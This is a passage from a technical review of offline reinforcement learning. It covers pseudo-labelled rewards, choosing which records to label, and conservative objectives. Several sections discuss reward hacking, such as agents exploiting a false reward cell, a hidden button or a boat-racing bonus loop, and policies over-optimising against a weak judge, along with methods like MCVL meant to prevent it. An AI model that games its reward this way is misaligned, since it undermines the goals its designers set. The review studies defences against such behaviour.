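| 0.95, 0.05 | 70.6 | 130.6 |
| 0.85, 0.08 | 72.4 | 122.9 |
| 0.95, 0.08 | 70.3 | 125.8 |
| No pseudo-labels | 77.4 | 128.1 |

On each dataset, only one of the four settings beat training on the 100 labels alone, and it was a different setting each time. Liu and colleagues report the best of the four scores as LEASE's result on each dataset. Someone without the true reward could not identify the best setting this way, and on this evidence would usually lose a few points by guessing. Liu and colleagues suggest a higher confidence threshold for the hand than for walking and a tighter disagreement threshold for CQL than for IQL, but two datasets are little evidence for a rule.

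### Errors that pass both thresholds

About one in eight of the labels that passed LEASE's filter was still wrong. Under any of the four settings, a pair can pass only if all three reward models favour the same segment. If each model were wrong on 15 per cent of pairs, independently of the others, all three would be wrong together on about 0.3 per cent of pairs, and about one in 180 unanimous labels would be wrong. The actual error rate was over twenty times higher, so the models must usually make the same mistakes.

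This is to be expected, since the models train on the same 100 comparisons. In the earlier example of the robot that falls over at high speed, three linear reward models would all overrate high speed by about the same amount, so their disagreement would be close to zero. Disagreement reveals errors that depend on chance differences between the models, such as their starting weights, but not errors that come from a gap in the data.

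High confidence is not much safer, because a small error repeated at every step can produce it. If the reward model overrates each step of one of two equally good 200-step segments by 0.01, their totals differ by 2. The Bradley-Terry model then prefers the overrated segment with a probability of 88 per cent, enough to pass a threshold of 0.85. The three models would also agree if they shared the error.

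The two thresholds also overlap. If three probabilities average at least 0.95, their standard deviation can't exceed about 0.07 (or 0.087 with the formula for small samples). A disagreement threshold of 0.08 therefore rejects almost nothing that passes a confidence threshold of 0.95.

Selecting confident pairs limits the loss measured against the pseudo-label, but the loss against the true label is large when a confident pseudo-label is wrong. The bound involves both losses, so Liu and colleagues' argument that selection keeps $\Omega$, the largest possible loss on one comparison, from growing too large holds only for the first. At a threshold of 0.85, every wrong label that survives the filter changes the loss on its pair by at least 1.7, and at 0.95 by at least 2.9. The filter first removes the less confident mistakes, which change the loss less, so a fall in the error rate from 14.6 to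 12.6 per cent need not reduce the total error that wrong labels add.

Such errors can compound when a language model trains repeatedly on its own labels. In *When Self-Belief Misleads*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained three models on mathematics problems without giving them the answers. For each problem, the model wrote several responses, the most common answer became the pseudo-label, and responses with that answer earned the reward. Performance rose at first and then collapsed. The share of correct pseudo-labels fell steadily before the collapse, because training on a wrong majority answer makes that answer more common in the next round.

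When Wang and colleagues masked the wrong pseudo-labels and trained on the rest, performance stayed stable. This is good evidence that the wrong labels caused the collapse and that removing them is enough to prevent it. But they used the true answers to identify the wrong labels. A filter based on how often the model's answers agree would keep many of the worst labels, because a model that gives the same wrong answer every time has perfect agreement.

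### Easy and hard comparisons in language-model training

Under the Bradley-Terry model, a confidence threshold of 85 per cent keeps only pairs whose predicted total rewards differ by at least 1.73, so it selects easy comparisons, where one option looks much better than the other. Researchers who train language models have used the same idea to remove labels that are probably noise from comparisons that people have already labelled.

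In *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model on a full set of human comparisons. They then ranked the pairs by the gap between the rewards it predicted for the two responses, kept those with the largest gaps, and trained a new reward model on them. To check what the gap measured, they had GPT-4 judge 512 pairs twelve times each. GPT-4 agreed with the human label on 83 per cent of pairs in the fifth with the largest gaps, but on less than half of those in the fifth with the smallest. The small-gap pairs evidently contained little reliable information about which response was better.

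They next trained language models against the filtered reward models and had GPT-4 compare the responses with those that people had preferred. Keeping 60 per cent of the pairs raised the win rate of Llama 2 7B from 80.1 to 89.8 per cent. The win rate of Mistral 7B rose from 64.3 to 75.0 per cent with half the pairs, and that of a 3-billion-parameter model from 64.8 to 69.9 per cent with 40 per cent of them. Random subsets did clearly worse, so the benefit did not come from having fewer pairs. These are the best results from several proportions, which slightly overstates the benefit of filtering, although the results for random subsets were chosen in the same way.

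Lin and colleagues found that performance usually peaked when they kept 50 to 60 per cent of the data and fell when they filtered further. They suggest that a reward model trained only on very clear preferences learns an overly simple preference, which is the language-model equivalent of losing coverage.

Their theoretical argument for large gaps is weaker than their experiments. It starts from the fact that one label treats a preference of probability $p$ as certain. For a single pair, the resulting squared error in the loss is

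$$(1-p)^2\Big(\log\frac{\sigma}{1-\sigma}\Big)^2,$$

where $\sigma$ is the probability that the reward model predicts. Lin and colleagues average the two factors separately and conclude that a higher average $p$ reduces the error. But they also define $p$ as the model's own prediction, so $p=\sigma$ and the factors move in opposite directions. Their product is 0.026 at $p=0.6$, 0.077 at 0.8 and 0.022 at 0.95. Extremely easy pairs do have small errors, but moderately easy ones have larger errors than hard ones.

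Other studies have favoured hard examples, where the gap is small. In 2026, Wibisono, Ismail and colleagues tried to resolve the disagreement in *Are Easier or Harder Examples Better?* by measuring difficulty with a reward model they treated as the truth, which separates a comparison's difficulty from mistakes in estimating it. They tested reward-model training, DPO and GRPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that scores each response against others to the same prompt. Easier pairs consistently gave better results, especially with smaller models, and this held when they added noise to the reward estimates. Training on the easiest 20 per cent of the data often matched or beat training on the full set, with a fifth of the compute.

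This is fairly strong evidence that easy pairs are a good default for language models. The right amount of filtering is less clear, since Wibisono and colleagues did well with 20 per cent of the data, while Lin and colleagues lost performance below about half. The results may differ because the studies measured difficulty differently. Lin and colleagues estimated the gaps with a model trained on the same noisy labels, so their largest gaps could include confident mistakes. Neither study tested robots or other sequential tasks, where a comparison covers many steps and a large gap in total reward does little to show which steps produced it.

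### Choosing transitions by their value

Conservative data sharing (CDS) selects which transitions the policy trains on, without changing their labels. Yu and colleagues developed it in 2021 for robots that share data between tasks, where the true reward for every task was available. In 2022 they combined it with reward labels of zero.

CDS uses the Q-function of a conservative learner such as CQL. It keeps an unlabelled transition $(s,a,s')$ only if

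$$Q(s,a)\ge q_k,$$

where $q_k$ is the value that marks off the top $k$ per cent of the labelled transitions. With $k=10$, an unlabelled transition has to look at least as valuable as the best tenth of the labelled data. All labelled transitions stay in.

A transition labelled zero can still pass, because its value includes later rewards. If it leads to a labelled state worth 50, it is worth 49.5 at $\gamma=0.99$, even with a reward of zero. If another transition has a true reward of 1 but leads only to other unlabelled transitions, its estimated value is near zero and CDS discards it. With zero labels, the rule therefore tends to keep behaviour that leads into the well-rewarded part of the labelled data.

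Yu and colleagues support this kind of selection with two theorems about how best to reweight the combined data. Let $p(s,a)$ be the share of each state-action pair after reweighting, $d_L$ its share in the labelled data alone, and $d^\pi$ the occupancy of the learned policy. The first theorem gives the distribution that minimises the reward bias of zero labels:

$$p(s,a)\propto\sqrt{d_L(s,a)\,d^\pi(s,a)}.$$

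The special case of a true reward of 1 everywhere shows where the square root comes from. If a fraction $c$ of all the steps have true labels, the labelled share of a pair's records is $f=c\,d_L/p$. Substituting this into the reward-bias term of the earlier bound gives

$$\frac{c}{1-\gamma}\Big(\sum_{s,a}\frac{d_L(s,a)\,d^\pi(s,a)}{p(s,a)}-1\Big),$$

and the square-root distribution makes the sum as small as possible. The data should therefore concentrate on pairs that the policy visits often and that have many true labels.

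Taken alone, this formula gives no weight to a pair without true labels, however useful its data might be. The second theorem corrects this by including the sampling error as well. It chooses $p$ to minimise

$$\sum_{s,a}\Big(C_1\frac{d^\pi(s,a)}{\sqrt{p(s,a)}}+C_2\,\frac{d_L(s,a)\,d^\pi(s,a)}{p(s,a)}\Big),$$

where the constants $C_1$ and $C_2$ depend on the amounts of labelled and unlabelled data. If only the second term mattered, the solution would be the square-root formula again. If only the first mattered, it would be $p\propto(d^\pi)^{2/3}$, which puts data wherever the policy goes, with or without labels. In both cases, the reweighted data should resemble the policy's own behaviour more closely than the raw data do.

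These formulas can't be used directly because they require the policy's occupancy, which is hard to estimate from fixed data and changes as the policy learns. Yu and colleagues use CDS as an approximation, since a learned policy tends to go where conservative values are high. The theorems support selecting data near the policy, but they don't show that a Q-value cut-off is the right way to do it.

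The next table compares selecting some of the unlabelled data with using all of it on Hopper. Each test had 10,000 labelled steps and about a million unlabelled ones, and CQL trained the policies. The first two rows average three training runs, and the others average ten.

| Labelled data | Unlabelled data | Labelled data only | Zero labels, all steps | Zero labels, CDS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | random | 77.1 | 78.6 | 81.5 |
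| Expert | medium | 77.1 | 64.4 | 78.3 |
| Expert | expert | 77.1 | 108.4 | 106.1 |
| Medium | random | 28.7 | 9.9 | 33.2 |
| Medium | expert | 28.7 | 106.7 | 108.9 |
| Random | medium | 9.6 | 47.1 | 63.5 |
| Random | expert | 9.6 | 95.9 | 101.2 |

Selection helped in six of the seven settings. The two most striking gains are from 64.4 to 78.3 and from 9.9 to 33.2, but in both cases the unselected data had made the policy worse than training on the labelled steps alone. CDS beat labelled-only training by only 1.2 and 4.5 points, so it mostly undid the harm. The result with random labelled and medium unlabelled data is better evidence that selection adds something, because zero labels had already helped a great deal there and CDS raised the score by another 16 points.

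With expert labelled data and medium unlabelled data, the harm probably came mostly from the behaviour in the added data, because training with true rewards scored no better than training with zero rewards. With medium labelled data and random unlabelled data, it probably came from the zero rewards. CDS recovered the loss in both cases. This fits the theory, in which data closer to the policy should reduce both sampling error and reward bias.

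CDS also helped on harder tasks. It raised the score from 33.1 to 47.1 in the large AntMaze but made no difference in the medium one. On ten tasks in which a simulated arm used camera images to pick up or place objects, average success was 60.8 per cent with labelled data only, 67.3 per cent with zero labels and 75.0 per cent with CDS added. Zero labels without selection lowered the success rate on the three placing tasks, and CDS brought it back to at least the level of the labelled data alone. On the four door and drawer tasks, the average rose from 56 to 71 per cent. Much of that gain came from door closing, where success rose from 12 to 54 per cent, but with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 42 points either way.

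CDS is safer with zero labels than it would be with a reward model's predictions. It keeps transitions with high estimated values, and an overestimated reward raises the estimated value of its own transition and of those leading to it. With predicted rewards, CDS would therefore tend to keep the most overrated transitions and discard the underrated ones. Zero labels can't overrate an unlabelled transition, so selecting by value doesn't favour such errors. Yu and colleagues' main experiments pair CDS with zero labels or true rewards, never with predicted ones, so their results don't show that it would filter out errors in a pseudo-labelled dataset.

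### Forecasting the effect of a transition

A more direct way to judge a transition is to check how training on it would change the policy. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) presents a method that does this, MCVL, designed for agents that collect new data as they learn, not for purely offline training. MCVL draws on an older theoretical proposal that an agent should judge any change to its goals by its current goals.

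When a new transition arrives, MCVL makes two copies of the learner. One copy trains for $l$ updates on the existing data, and the other trains for $l$ updates on the existing data plus the new transition. MCVL then runs both resulting policies for $n$ steps from the same starting states and estimates their returns as

$$\hat G_n=\sum_{t=0}^{n-1}\gamma^t\,\hat r(s_t,a_t)+\gamma^n Q(s_n,a_n).$$

The comparison uses the real learner's reward model $\hat r$ and Q-function, both frozen while it runs. MCVL adds the new transition to the data if doing so does not lower the estimated return. Otherwise, it discards the transition and restarts the episode. To save time, MCVL runs the forecast only when the observed reward differs from the reward model's prediction by more than a set amount, and it accepts all other transitions unchecked.

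In one test environment, an agent earns reward by moving a box up, but stepping on a certain cell at the bottom gives a false reward of 5 and leads the agent to push the box down. An ordinary learner finds the cell and keeps returning to it. MCVL's reward model has trained only on a version of the environment without the false reward, so it gives the cell no special value. The forecast policy trained on the new transition goes to the cell and pushes the box down, so the frozen reward model scores it lower than the policy trained without that transition. MCVL therefore rejects the transition.

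Opryshko and colleagues tested MCVL in four grid environments and three simulated robot tasks with added false rewards from sources such as a hidden button and faulty sensors. The ordinary learners exploited the false rewards in every environment. Averaged over ten runs, MCVL performed about as well as a learner trained on the true reward. On the robot tasks, it took 1.8 to 4.2 times as long to train.

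Tests of simpler versions of MCVL help explain which parts matter. Comparing the policy before and after a single update did not reliably prevent reward hacking, because a single transition changes the policy very little until the Q-function already overvalues the new behaviour. Discarding every transition with a surprising reward, without a forecast, prevented the agent from learning about legitimate new rewards. Replacing the rewards of rejected transitions with large penalties worked less well because the penalties stopped the forecast policies from showing the harmful behaviour that MCVL is meant to detect.

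Opryshko and colleagues also prove a guarantee. If the estimated returns of both forecast policies are within $\epsilon$ of their true returns, MCVL rejects any transition that would lower the true return by more than $2\epsilon$ and never rejects one that would raise it by more than $2\epsilon$. When the model of the environment is exact,

$$\epsilon\le\frac{1-\gamma^n}{1-\gamma}\,\epsilon_R+\gamma^n\epsilon_Q,$$

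where $\epsilon_R$ and $\epsilon_Q$ are the largest errors in the reward model and the Q-function. With $\gamma=0.99$, $n=100$, $\epsilon_R=0.05$ and $\epsilon_Q=5$, this gives $\epsilon\approx5$, so a harmful transition could cost up to 10 in true return and still pass. The guarantee also covers each transition separately, and small losses could build up over many of them.

A hacking policy tends to exploit the largest reward error, so assuming that this error is small leaves out much of the problem. In the earlier example of the odd manoeuvre, the reward model overrates one action by 0.5. The bound would then allow a loss of more than 60, which exceeds the behaviour policy's entire return of 49.6. Opryshko and colleagues acknowledge that MCVL can't reject a hack that its reward model already rates highly. Their example is a boat-racing game in which an agent learned to collect bonuses repeatedly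 and stopped following the course. If the reward model had learned to rate the bonuses highly, the forecast would favour that behaviour.

They compared MCVL with Laidlaw and colleagues' approach, which penalises moving away from a safe policy. In one grid environment, no penalty weight in any of ten runs ranked the truly best policy above both the hacking policy and the safe one. In the other three, the share of runs in which some weight did so ranged from none to all, depending on the form of the penalty and how they derived the policies. This supports filtering when good behaviour differs greatly from the safe policy, although they compared finished policies and did not train any with the penalty.

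Using MCVL offline would raise several difficulties. It needs initial data without hacks, though a small set of trustworthy labels might serve. It also needs an environment, or a model of one, in which to run the forecast policies. Most of the tests used the real environment, and only the box task was also tested with a learned model, which worked. Checking every transition would also take a lot of computation. With two forecasts per transition and 300 updates per forecast, a million transitions would take 600 million updates.

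In MCVL's own setting, the check is triggered when a false reward from the environment contradicts the reward model's prediction. A pseudo-label is itself the reward model's prediction, so it would never trigger the check. Even if a designer ran the check on every record, the model that produced a wrong label would also score the policy that exploits it. LEASE's thresholds have the same weakness because they also rely on the models that made the labels. Detecting a confident error takes information that those models don't have, such as the record's true reward.

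## Choosing which records to have labelled

A designer can usually obtain true rewards, but only for a limited number of records. Suppose the designer has a large dataset without rewards and can have $B$ records labelled with their true rewards. The designer has to choose those records before there is a reward model whose errors could guide the choice.

### Labels that inform only their own state

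*Which Rewards Matter?* (Chaudhari, Thomas and colleagues, 2025) studies a version of this problem without a reward model. The designer picks $B$ states, and every record that starts in one of them gets its true reward. All other records normally get zero, as in Yu and colleagues' UDS, and an offline learner trains on the resulting data. A label therefore gives the learner no information about similar states.

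They compared several ways of picking the states. Uniform choice picks at random, and frequency-based choice favours states that are common in the data. Guided choice starts out like frequency-based choice, then shifts towards states that come one step before the state with the highest estimated value. Greedy choice repeatedly adds the state whose label most improves the true return of the resulting policy. Finding that return means running every candidate policy, which offline learning is supposed to avoid, so greedy choice is mainly useful for showing how much a good selection could achieve. It matched an exhaustive search on all six small test problems.

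The table gives average returns on three of these problems. Graph has two rows of eight nodes, and every move earns a reward. Tree is a branching path on which 15 per cent of moves go the wrong way. TwoRooms has two rooms joined by a doorway and gives a reward only at a goal in the far room.

| Problem and share of states labelled | Uniform | Frequency | Guided | Greedy | Greedy, 90% labelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
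| Graph, 10% | 2.9 | 3.8 | 3.7 | 7.0 | 8.0 |
| Tree, 10% | 5.7 | 6.1 | 8.0 | 16.8 | 17.7 |
| TwoRooms, 50% | 0.72 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

On Tree, labelling the right tenth of the states gives about 95 per cent of the return available from labelling nearly all of them. Choosing states by the simple rules gives less than half of that return.

Chaudhari and colleagues found that the best sets contained states along the highest-return paths. Where moves could go wrong, these sets also contained states near those paths, which help the policy get back after a slip. Even when the budget was small, the best sets included states with large penalties.

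Labelling penalties matters because unlabelled records get a default reward of zero, which makes a penalty look harmless. In CliffWalk, where the agent has to avoid a heavily penalised fall, labelling 30 per cent of states uniformly gave a return of −1,275. Labelling states that the current policy visits gave −93, close to the best possible −84. Of these strategies, labelling visited states is the most direct remedy for reward hacking, because an overrated state that attracts the policy soon gets its true label.

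Uniform choice probably does best in TwoRooms because the rewarded states are in the far room, where the recorded behaviour seldom goes. Its returns with 30, 50 and 70 per cent of states labelled were 0.53, 0.72 and 0.91, close to the chance of including at least one of two particular states, which is 0.51, 0.75 and 0.91. Chaudhari and colleagues instead attribute its lead to the doorway, which is rarely visited but which every good route must cross. That can't be quite right, because the doorway's true reward is zero, the same as the default, so labelling it changes nothing in the data.

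### The part of the shortfall that labels can reduce

A label is more useful if the designer keeps it and uses it to fit a reward model, because it then also informs predictions for similar records. Zhang and colleagues, who all worked on the earlier study, developed SURE (successor-guided uncertainty reduction) to select records in this case.

SURE uses the linear reward model described earlier, fitted by ridge regression. The model's uncertainty about a pair with features $\phi$ is

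$$\sigma(s,a)^2=\phi^\top\Lambda^{-1}\phi,\qquad \Lambda=\lambda I+\sum_{\text{labelled}}\phi_i\phi_i^\top .$$

If each pair has its own feature and $\lambda=1$, then a pair's $\sigma^2$ is $1/(1+n)$ after $n$ labels on it. When pairs share features, a label on one also reduces the uncertainty about the others.

The policy trains on a pessimistic reward $\underline r$, which is the model's prediction minus a multiple $\alpha$ of its uncertainty. With high probability, $\underline r$ never exceeds the true reward. Let $\hat\pi$ be the learned policy and $\pi^*$ the truly best one. Its shortfall splits into three parts:

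$$J_r(\pi^*)-J_r(\hat\pi)=\big[J_r(\pi^*)-J_{\underline r}(\pi^*)\big]+\big[J_{\underline r}(\pi^*)-J_{\underline r}(\hat\pi)\big]+\big[J_{\underline r}(\hat\pi)-J_r(\hat\pi)\big].$$

As with zero labels, the last bracket can't be positive. The middle bracket is the offline learner's failure to find the best policy for the rewards it was given. Zhang and colleagues bound it by a quantity $\Gamma(\mathcal D)$ that depends on the recorded transitions and not on which of them have labels. The first bracket is the amount by which the pessimistic reward underrates the best policy, and it is at most $2\alpha\sigma$ per step. Together these give

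$$J_r(\pi^*)-J_r(\hat\pi)\;\le\;\Gamma(\mathcal D)+\frac{2\alpha}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\mathbb E_{(s,a)\sim d^{\pi^*}}\big[\sigma(s,a)^2\big]} .$$

Only the second term depends on the labels, and it includes uncertainty only along the best policy's path. With $\gamma=0.99$ and $\alpha=1$, an average $\sigma^2$ of 0.01 along that path adds 20 to the bound. To halve this, the average must fall to 0.0025, which takes about four times as many labels. If the best policy relies on features that the data don't cover at all, no choice of records to label will help.

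In this argument, pessimism alone protects against overrated rewards, or Type I errors in Rashidinejad and Tian's terms. Label selection keeps that pessimism from undervaluing good behaviour, which is a Type II error.

### Reachability times uncertainty

SURE has to estimate where the best policy goes, because this isn't known before training. It trains a policy on the labels collected so far and takes the records with the highest estimated values as targets (64 of them in HalfCheetah). For each unlabelled record, it then uses successor features to estimate how much the policy, starting from that record, would visit the targets or pairs with similar features. Successor features are the expected discounted sum of the features that the policy will encounter. If each pair has its own feature, the discount factor is 0.99 and the policy is certain to pass through a target once, ten steps later,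 the result for that target is $0.99^{10}\approx0.90$.

SURE averages these numbers over the targets and rescales them to sum to one across the unlabelled records. It then mixes in the recorded behaviour's own frequencies with a weight of 10 per cent, as a safeguard against poor early value estimates. Calling the result $\rho$, the score is

$$\text{score}(s,a)=\rho(s,a)\,\frac{\sigma(s,a)^2}{1+\sigma(s,a)^2}.$$

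Take two candidate records in a maze, one in the corridor that leads to the goal and one in a dead end. Suppose $\rho$ is 0.02 for the corridor and 0.002 for the dead end. Three records of the corridor pair already have labels, so its $\sigma^2$ is 0.25, while the dead end has none and its $\sigma^2$ is 1. The scores are

$$0.02\times\frac{0.25}{1.25}=0.004\qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.002\times\frac{1}{2}=0.001,$$

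so SURE labels the corridor record. A rule based on uncertainty alone would choose the dead end. A rule based on reachability alone would keep choosing the corridor however many labels it had, whereas SURE would switch to the dead end once the corridor pair had 19 labels, if $\rho$ stayed the same.

The score is a shortcut meant to save computation, though it saves little when there are far more records than features. Zhang and colleagues also derive the exact amount by which a new label reduces the average uncertainty, weighted by $\rho$. When every pair has its own feature, this amount is $\rho\sigma^4/(1+\sigma^2)$, which is 0.001 for both records. SURE therefore favours reachable states more than it would if it used the exact reduction.

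### How many labels SURE needed

Zhang and colleagues first tested SURE on artificial problems that satisfy the theory's assumptions exactly. With 48 states and 4,096 recorded transitions, SURE needed 12 labels to reach 95 per cent of the return achieved with every record labelled. Choosing records uniformly at random required 132. The exact rule also required 12, so SURE's shortcut did not increase the number of labels needed in this test.

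Two details make this gap less dramatic. The reward depends on only eight known features, so eight well-chosen exact labels are nearly enough to determine it everywhere, and all methods started with four random labels. Every label count that Zhang and colleagues report for these problems is four plus a power of two, so they probably tested only those counts. If so, uniform choice needed between 69 and 132 labels.

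The harder tests used D4RL data, features learned from the data, and IQL as the offline learning algorithm. The table gives the percentage of states that each method needed labelled to reach 95 per cent of the full-feedback return, averaged over 50 runs. "Information-directed" is an older method that picks the states whose labels are most likely to reveal which of several promising policies is best. "Guided" is the rule from Chaudhari and colleagues' study.

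| Dataset | SURE | Uncertainty only | Reachability only | Information-directed | Guided | Uniform |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium maze | 0.20 | 1.96 | 1.46 | 0.32 | 1.74 | 2.25 |
| Large maze | 0.15 | 2.79 | 2.51 | 0.64 | 3.28 | 2.88 |
| HalfCheetah, medium-replay | 0.71 | 2.49 | 4.10 | 6.18 | 6.64 | 7.06 |

On HalfCheetah, SURE needed about 1,400 labels, while uniform random choice needed about 14,000. SURE's score combines uncertainty and reachability, and neither works well alone. In the large maze, choosing by uncertainty was hardly better than choosing at random, because most of the maze is uncertain but irrelevant to reaching the goal. On HalfCheetah, choosing by reachability needed almost six times as many labels as SURE. Zhang and colleagues suggest that reward uncertainty is the main obstacle there, because the states have many dimensions and there is no route to a goal.

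SURE's advantage on HalfCheetah appears only near the top of the range. SURE needed labels for 0.30 per cent of the states to reach 80 per cent of the full-feedback return, and uniform choice needed them for 0.36 per cent. The comparison also lacks a policy trained on zero or random rewards, a check Li and colleagues recommend, so it is unclear how much of that 80 per cent required labels.

The results don't depend on IQL. Zhang and colleagues repeated two of the tests with other backbones, measuring the percentage of states needed to reach 90 per cent of the return each backbone achieved with full feedback.

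| Backbone and dataset | SURE | Uniform |
|---|---|---|
| CQL, medium maze | 0.16 | 2.00 |
| CQL, HalfCheetah | 0.55 | 2.44 |
| TD3+BC, medium maze | 0.14 | 1.92 |
| TD3+BC, HalfCheetah | 0.52 | 2.36 |

Every run, including those with uniform choice, used the pessimistic reward from Hu and colleagues' work on data sharing. The experiments therefore show that careful selection helps a learner that already uses pessimistic rewards, but not how selection would perform without them.

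SURE also takes more computation, because it retrains the policy after every 64 labels. In the large maze it used about 20 times as much computation as uniform choice, but needed about 30 times fewer labels at the 90 per cent level. The extra computation is worthwhile if each label takes a person's time or a laboratory test. However, the labels in these tests were exact numbers from a simulator, and human labels would be noisier.

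### Choosing which comparisons to ask for

When people compare trajectories, the designer has to choose pairs. These can come from the dataset, as in Shin and colleagues' work, or from a simulator learned from the dataset. Pace, Schölkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, analysed both options. With $N_p$ comparisons of recorded trajectories, the learned policy's shortfall is at most

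$$\epsilon_T+2a\kappa\,C_R\sqrt{c/N_p}.$$

Here $\epsilon_T$ is the loss from not knowing the environment exactly, and $c$ collects constants and logarithmic terms. The factor $\kappa$ is large when differences in reward barely change people's choices, and $a$ is 1 if the pairs are random but may be lower if the designer picks pairs on which the reward models disagree. $C_R$ measures how poorly the recorded trajectories cover the best policy's behaviour, and it can be very large because each comparison involves whole trajectories.

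Their own method, Sim-OPRL, removes $C_R$ from the bound. It trains several reward models and finds a good policy for each one inside the learned simulator, with a penalty for entering regions where the simulator is unreliable. It then runs these policies in the simulator and requests a label for the pair of trajectories on which the reward models disagree most. All the labels therefore concern behaviour that could turn out to be the best.

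A poor simulator still makes the comparisons less useful. The number of comparisons needed for a shortfall of $\epsilon$ grows as $1/(\epsilon-\epsilon_T)^2$. If $\epsilon_T$ is 10, getting within 15 points of the best policy takes four times as many comparisons as getting within 20.

Pace and colleagues counted the comparisons needed to get within 20 points of the best policy on a 100-point scale. On random HalfCheetah data, Sim-OPRL needed 50, compared with 71 for recorded pairs chosen by disagreement and 108 for recorded pairs chosen at random. In a simulation of sepsis treatment, it needed 225, compared with 642 for recorded pairs chosen by disagreement. With Sim-OPRL, doctors would have to judge invented patient histories, which may be harder than judging real ones but avoids showing them anyone's records. Like SURE, Sim-OPRL trains the final policy on rewards reduced by their uncertainty.

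*OPRIDE* applies a similar idea to recorded trajectories. It trains several reward models and a value function for each, then picks the pair $(\tau_1,\tau_2)$ that maximises

$$\big|\big(V_i(\tau_1)-V_j(\tau_1)\big)-\big(V_i(\tau_2)-V_j(\tau_2)\big)\big| .$$

If one value function gives the two trajectories 10 and 4 and another gives them 5 and 9, the differences are 6 and −4, so the result is 10, and a person's choice between the trajectories will count against one of the functions. If the first function is 5 higher than the second on both trajectories, the result is zero, which is right because a comparison can't reveal a constant difference.

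With ten comparisons per task and the same training method afterwards, this rule averaged 83.5 over seven Meta-World tasks, compared with 58.1 for random pairs and 56.8 for pairs chosen by disagreement between the reward models. Two tasks, inserting a peg and sweeping, account for nearly two thirds of the lead over random pairs. On some tasks the labels hardly mattered. At pushing an object, for example, *OPRIDE* scored 59.1 and a policy trained on zero rewards scored 57.5.

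These results agree with SURE's. Uncertainty about the reward is a poor guide to which records to label unless the labels could change which policy looks best.

Language models may need such selection less. In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested selection in online DPO, where the model being trained writes the responses that a judge compares. They chose prompts on which the model was uncertain, then the pairs of responses with the largest gap in estimated reward. This gave no consistent improvement over random pairs and made each round of training about 20 times slower. They tested only one selection rule, on models of up to 7 billion parameters. They suggest that random pairs work well because the responses already come from the current model. An offline designer lacks that advantage, and SURE's reachability term is an attempt to make up for it.

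### Final return and reward hacking

None of the offline studies in this section measured reward hacking directly. They report the true return of the final policy, or a score or label count based on it. *OPRIDE* infers from such scores that its method reduces over-optimisation. But a higher return can mean either that the policy exploits less behaviour that the reward model overrated or that it misses fewer good behaviours that the model underrated. SURE's theory attributes the benefit of better labels to the second cause.

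Oh and colleagues came closer to a direct measurement by tracking both the judge's approval and accuracy on standard benchmarks. With a weak judge, some models won more than 90 per cent of comparisons against their starting point while their benchmark accuracy fell by more than 10 points. For one small model, Gemma-2B, random selection with this judge lowered accuracy by 12.4 points on average, compared with 0.4 points for active selection. The average for random selection includes some runs that collapsed, and stronger models showed much smaller differences. The judge was also meant to measure something other than benchmark accuracy, so these results are only indirect evidence that selection can limit over-optimisation.

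In an earlier method, ReQueST, people assign rewards to hypothetical behaviour generated with a model of the environment. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (2019) reports that the method detected reward hacking before the agent was deployed, in tests including a simulated car race.

A simple check for the offline studies is to compare the final policy's learned return with its true return. Zhang and colleagues ran each policy 100 times or more in a simulator that supplies the true rewards, so adding up the learned rewards on the same runs would have taken very little extra work.

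## Conservative learning objectives

Most of the rewards come from a model, even when a designer chooses carefully which records to label. SURE and Sim-OPRL therefore train their final policies on learned rewards, each lowered in proportion to its uncertainty. A designer can also keep the policy close to the recorded behaviour, as TD3+BC does, or lower the value estimates where data are scarce, as CQL does. Neither method corrects a wrong reward on behaviour that the data contain.

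### Caution in the policy, the values and the reward

In the earlier example, the model predicts 0.8 for an odd manoeuvre that is worth 0.3 and makes up 2 per cent of the recorded steps. A policy that spends 60 per cent of its time on the manoeuvre loses 11.6 in true return.

Keeping the policy near the data limits this loss. If the policy can perform the manoeuvre at most twice as often as it occurs in the data, it loses 0.4. But the limit applies whether or not the model is right. If the manoeuvre really were worth 0.8, the same limit would cut the available gain from 17.4 to 0.6.

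Conservative value estimates help even less here. In a dataset of a million steps, the manoeuvre appears 20,000 times. When each state-action pair has its own feature, the penalty in pessimistic value iteration shrinks as $1/\sqrt{1+n}$ with the number of records $n$, so the penalty on the manoeuvre is 0.7 per cent of the penalty on an unrecorded action. CQL lowers the estimated values of actions that are missing from the data, but the data includes the manoeuvre. CQL also guarantees that the estimated value won't exceed the policy's return under the rewards in the data, but those rewards are wrong.

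A penalty on the reward depends on the number of labels, not the number of records. Suppose only three of the manoeuvre's 20,000 records have true labels. With $\lambda=1$, SURE's uncertainty formula gives the manoeuvre a $\sigma$ of $1/\sqrt{1+3}=0.5$. Subtracting one $\sigma$ lowers its reward from 0.8 to 0.3. Ordinary steps have hundreds of labels, so their rewards stay close to the true value of 0.5, and the manoeuvre no longer appears better than they do. The data contain plenty of evidence about where the manoeuvre leads but very little about its reward, and only the reward penalty takes this into account.

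### Provable Data Sharing

*The Provable Benefits of Unsupervised Data Sharing for Offline Reinforcement Learning* builds this penalty into a method called Provable Data Sharing (PDS). In its practical form, PDS trains an ensemble of reward networks on the labelled steps. For each unlabelled step it takes the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of their predictions and assigns the reward

$$\underline r(s,a)=\max\{\mu(s,a)-k\,\sigma(s,a),\;0\}.$$

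If the predictions average 0.7 with a standard deviation of 0.2, the label is 0.5 at $k=1$, 0.1 at $k=3$ and zero at $k=4$. IQL, an offline learner, then trains on these labels. Setting $k=0$ gives plain reward prediction. As $k$ grows, every label on which the networks disagree becomes zero, which is Yu and colleagues' zero labelling. PDS therefore covers the range between the two approaches whose results conflicted in earlier experiments.

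A designer without the true reward can't find the best $k$ by testing policies. Hu and colleagues therefore set it automatically, and start from the lowest of ten predictions instead of the mean:

$$\underline r=\max\Big\{\min_j\hat r_j-k\,\sigma,\;0\Big\},\qquad k=25\cdot\frac{\max(\mu_L-\mu_U,\,0)}{|\mu_L|+\epsilon}.$$

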